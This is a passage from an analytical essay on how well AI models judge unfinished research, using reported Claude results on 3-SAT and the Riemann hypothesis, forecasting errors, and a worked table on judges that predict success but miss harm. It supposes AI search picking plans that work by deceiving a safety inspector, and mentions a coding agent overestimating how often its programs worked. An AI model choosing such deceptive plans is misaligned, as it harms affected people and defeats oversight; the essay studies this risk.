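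In October, an internal Claude model found a new algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three of them. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the time needed must grow exponentially with n. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes this with an algorithm whose running time is exponential in a quantity that grows more slowly than n. According to the paper, the model found the core algorithm using 14 million output tokens and no human input, and researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation.

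Running the algorithm on examples probably could not have guided this discovery. OpenAI announced a similar result at about the same time. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that even the fastest version of OpenAI's algorithm does nothing cleverer than try every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. No test run could show that such an algorithm is faster. If the same is true of Anthropic's algorithm, the model must have recognized its progress by mathematical reasoning.

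A person had a larger role in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself, which the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge found with Claude and released in November. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an account in which Alpöge chose to combine two ideas from a simplified setting and guided the work to a similar situation in the real problem. Claude then increasingly took the lead, for example by suggesting that a known construction be applied about √X times in a row in a calculation of length X, which Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians. Alpöge thus made the early choices of direction, when unfinished work is hardest to judge, and Claude made many of the later ones.

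Progress was also visible in the partial proof. Once the construction had given them part of what they needed, and they saw that repeating it would give them more, Alpöge was sure they would succeed. A long search is much easier when progress is this visible, whoever is judging it.

Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians used several proof checkers to confirm every step of the finished proof, which is 17 million lines of Lean. During the work, checking intermediate results can keep errors from accumulating, but it doesn't show which results the proof will need.

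We can't tell from these successes how good the models' judgment was, because a strong policy can make up for a weak judge. If the 3-SAT algorithm had been a one-in-a-trillion idea for the model, 14 million tokens would have been far too few to find it by blind trial and error. Either the model was good at recognizing promising lines of work, or it was already fairly likely to produce the right ones, in which case the discovery was not far outside the policy's support, even if it surprised people. Even so, the optimist can no longer argue that noise in judging unfinished work keeps AI systems from solving very hard problems.

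Published results also leave out most failures. Successes are no longer isolated, and Williams reports that OpenAI released 706 significant mathematical results at once in October. But we can't calculate the success rate without knowing how many attempts the companies started.

In a post quoted by Mowshowitz, the prominent pessimist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. Williams thinks this ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming. Both views are compatible with the optimist's argument about plans that nobody can test, but Yudkowsky's example of AI research shows that testable work alone could cause concern.

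### Forecasting whether research will succeed

Forecasts of these results were mostly far too cautious. According to Williams, the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Experienced forecasters gave a 10 percent chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium Prize problems, which include the hypothesis, by the end of the year. Mowshowitz reports that a week before the announcement, the forecast on Metaculus was still 2035. These forecasts don't show how well people can judge work in progress, because the forecasters couldn't see the work.

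Claude did no better when it judged the effort as an outsider. In an exchange that Mowshowitz describes, someone asked it how likely this kind of effort was to prove the hypothesis within 40 days. It answered 0.05 percent and called any estimate above 0.5 percent "badly miscalibrated". Claude missed the hint, in the question itself, that this might already have happened. This is a single exchange, which people shared because the answer was so wrong, and unlikely events do sometimes happen.

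The August project is more informative because Claude was assessing its own prospects. Anthropic describes Claude as skeptical at first that it could make meaningful progress, possibly because it had learned from its training data how hard open problems are. The employee mostly sent messages such as "keep going", which seemed to help even though they contained no information about which ideas were good. Claude could find a productive line of work despite underestimating its chance of success.

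GPT-5.2-Codex made the opposite error in Kaddour and colleagues' tests of coding agents, greatly overestimating how often finished programs worked. A model can apparently be too confident about work that looks complete and too doubtful about a problem reputed to be impossible. More capable models may well forecast better, but these cases are no reason to assume their forecasts improve as quickly as their ability to do the work.

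A search can tolerate some of these errors. If a judge underestimates every direction's chance of success by the same factor, it still ranks them correctly, and the search continues with the best one. The error matters when a program has to decide whether to give up. If the judge's estimates were a hundred times too low, it would score a direction with a 5 percent chance of success at 0.05 percent. A program that abandoned anything below 1 percent would drop that direction, but one with a fixed budget and instructions to keep trying would not.

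Errors that change the ranking are more harmful, and encouragement can't correct them. If a judge ranks a polished dead end above a rough draft that could succeed, a search that follows that ranking will use its compute budget on the dead end.

### Reliable about what?

A judge that is very good at recognizing what will succeed can still be poor at recognizing what people want. Suppose a model proposes 1,000 plans for a task. Ten would work acceptably, ten would work by harmful means, such as deceiving a safety inspector, and 980 would fail harmlessly. A program picks at random from the plans the judge approves.

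| What the judge recognizes | An acceptable plan works | A harmful plan works | The plan fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | 1% | 98% |
| Only harm | 1% | 0% | 99% |
| Only what will work | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| What will work, and 90% of harmful plans | 91% | 9% | 0% |
| Both, without error | 100% | 0% | 0% |

In an invented example, a judge that learns to recognize which plans will work raises the chance of a harmful success from 1 to 50 percent. It would then have to catch about 99 percent of the harmful plans to bring that chance back to 1 percent. Harmful plans may be much rarer in practice, but whenever some of them work, a judge that gets better at predicting success also has to get better at recognizing harm.

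The pessimist's multiplication applies here too. If a search makes 20 choices like this one with the judge in the fourth row, the chance that at least one of them is harmful is about 85 percent. A judge that missed only 1 percent of the harmful plans would reduce this to about 18 percent. Over a long search, one kind of accuracy therefore makes the whole plan more likely to work, while the other makes it less likely to do damage.

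General ability should help a model judge both whether something worked and whether people would approve of how it was done. A model that understands people well can better predict what they would object to, and a stronger model may notice side effects that a weaker one would miss. But developers can get far more evidence to train the first kind of judgment. Tests, experiments and proof checkers can provide millions of examples of what worked and what didn't, while evidence about approval usually has to come from people, who may disagree or overlook harm.

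A model's judgment may also lag behind changes in what it has learned. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight small models on invented facts and found that they could recognize a correct fact before they could produce it. This fits the pessimist's claim that judging is easier than solving. But when the researchers later changed a fact, the models gave the new answer yet accepted both the new and the old one when asked to check answers. If the same happened with rules of conduct, a model might follow a new rule in its own work while still approving work that followed the old one. The experiment tested only factual recall, so this remains a conjecture.

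In mathematics the two kinds of judgment are almost the same, because a valid proof of the intended statement is most of what people want. But someone still has to decide whether the formal statement is the intended one. According to Anthropic's 3-SAT paper, as quoted by Novaknown in *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), AI models compared the Lean proof with the printed one because no mechanical check did. Szeider examined the formal statement behind OpenAI's result and found that it expresses the intended theorem, though with a weaker bound on the running time.

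Mathematicians also want to understand a proof, and a checker doesn't measure whether they can. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Lean established that the theorem is true but didn't give the explanation many mathematicians had hoped for.

This gap does no harm in mathematics, but a similar gap could do harm in work that affects people directly, such as the hospital schedule described earlier, which saved money but left night shifts dangerously understaffed.
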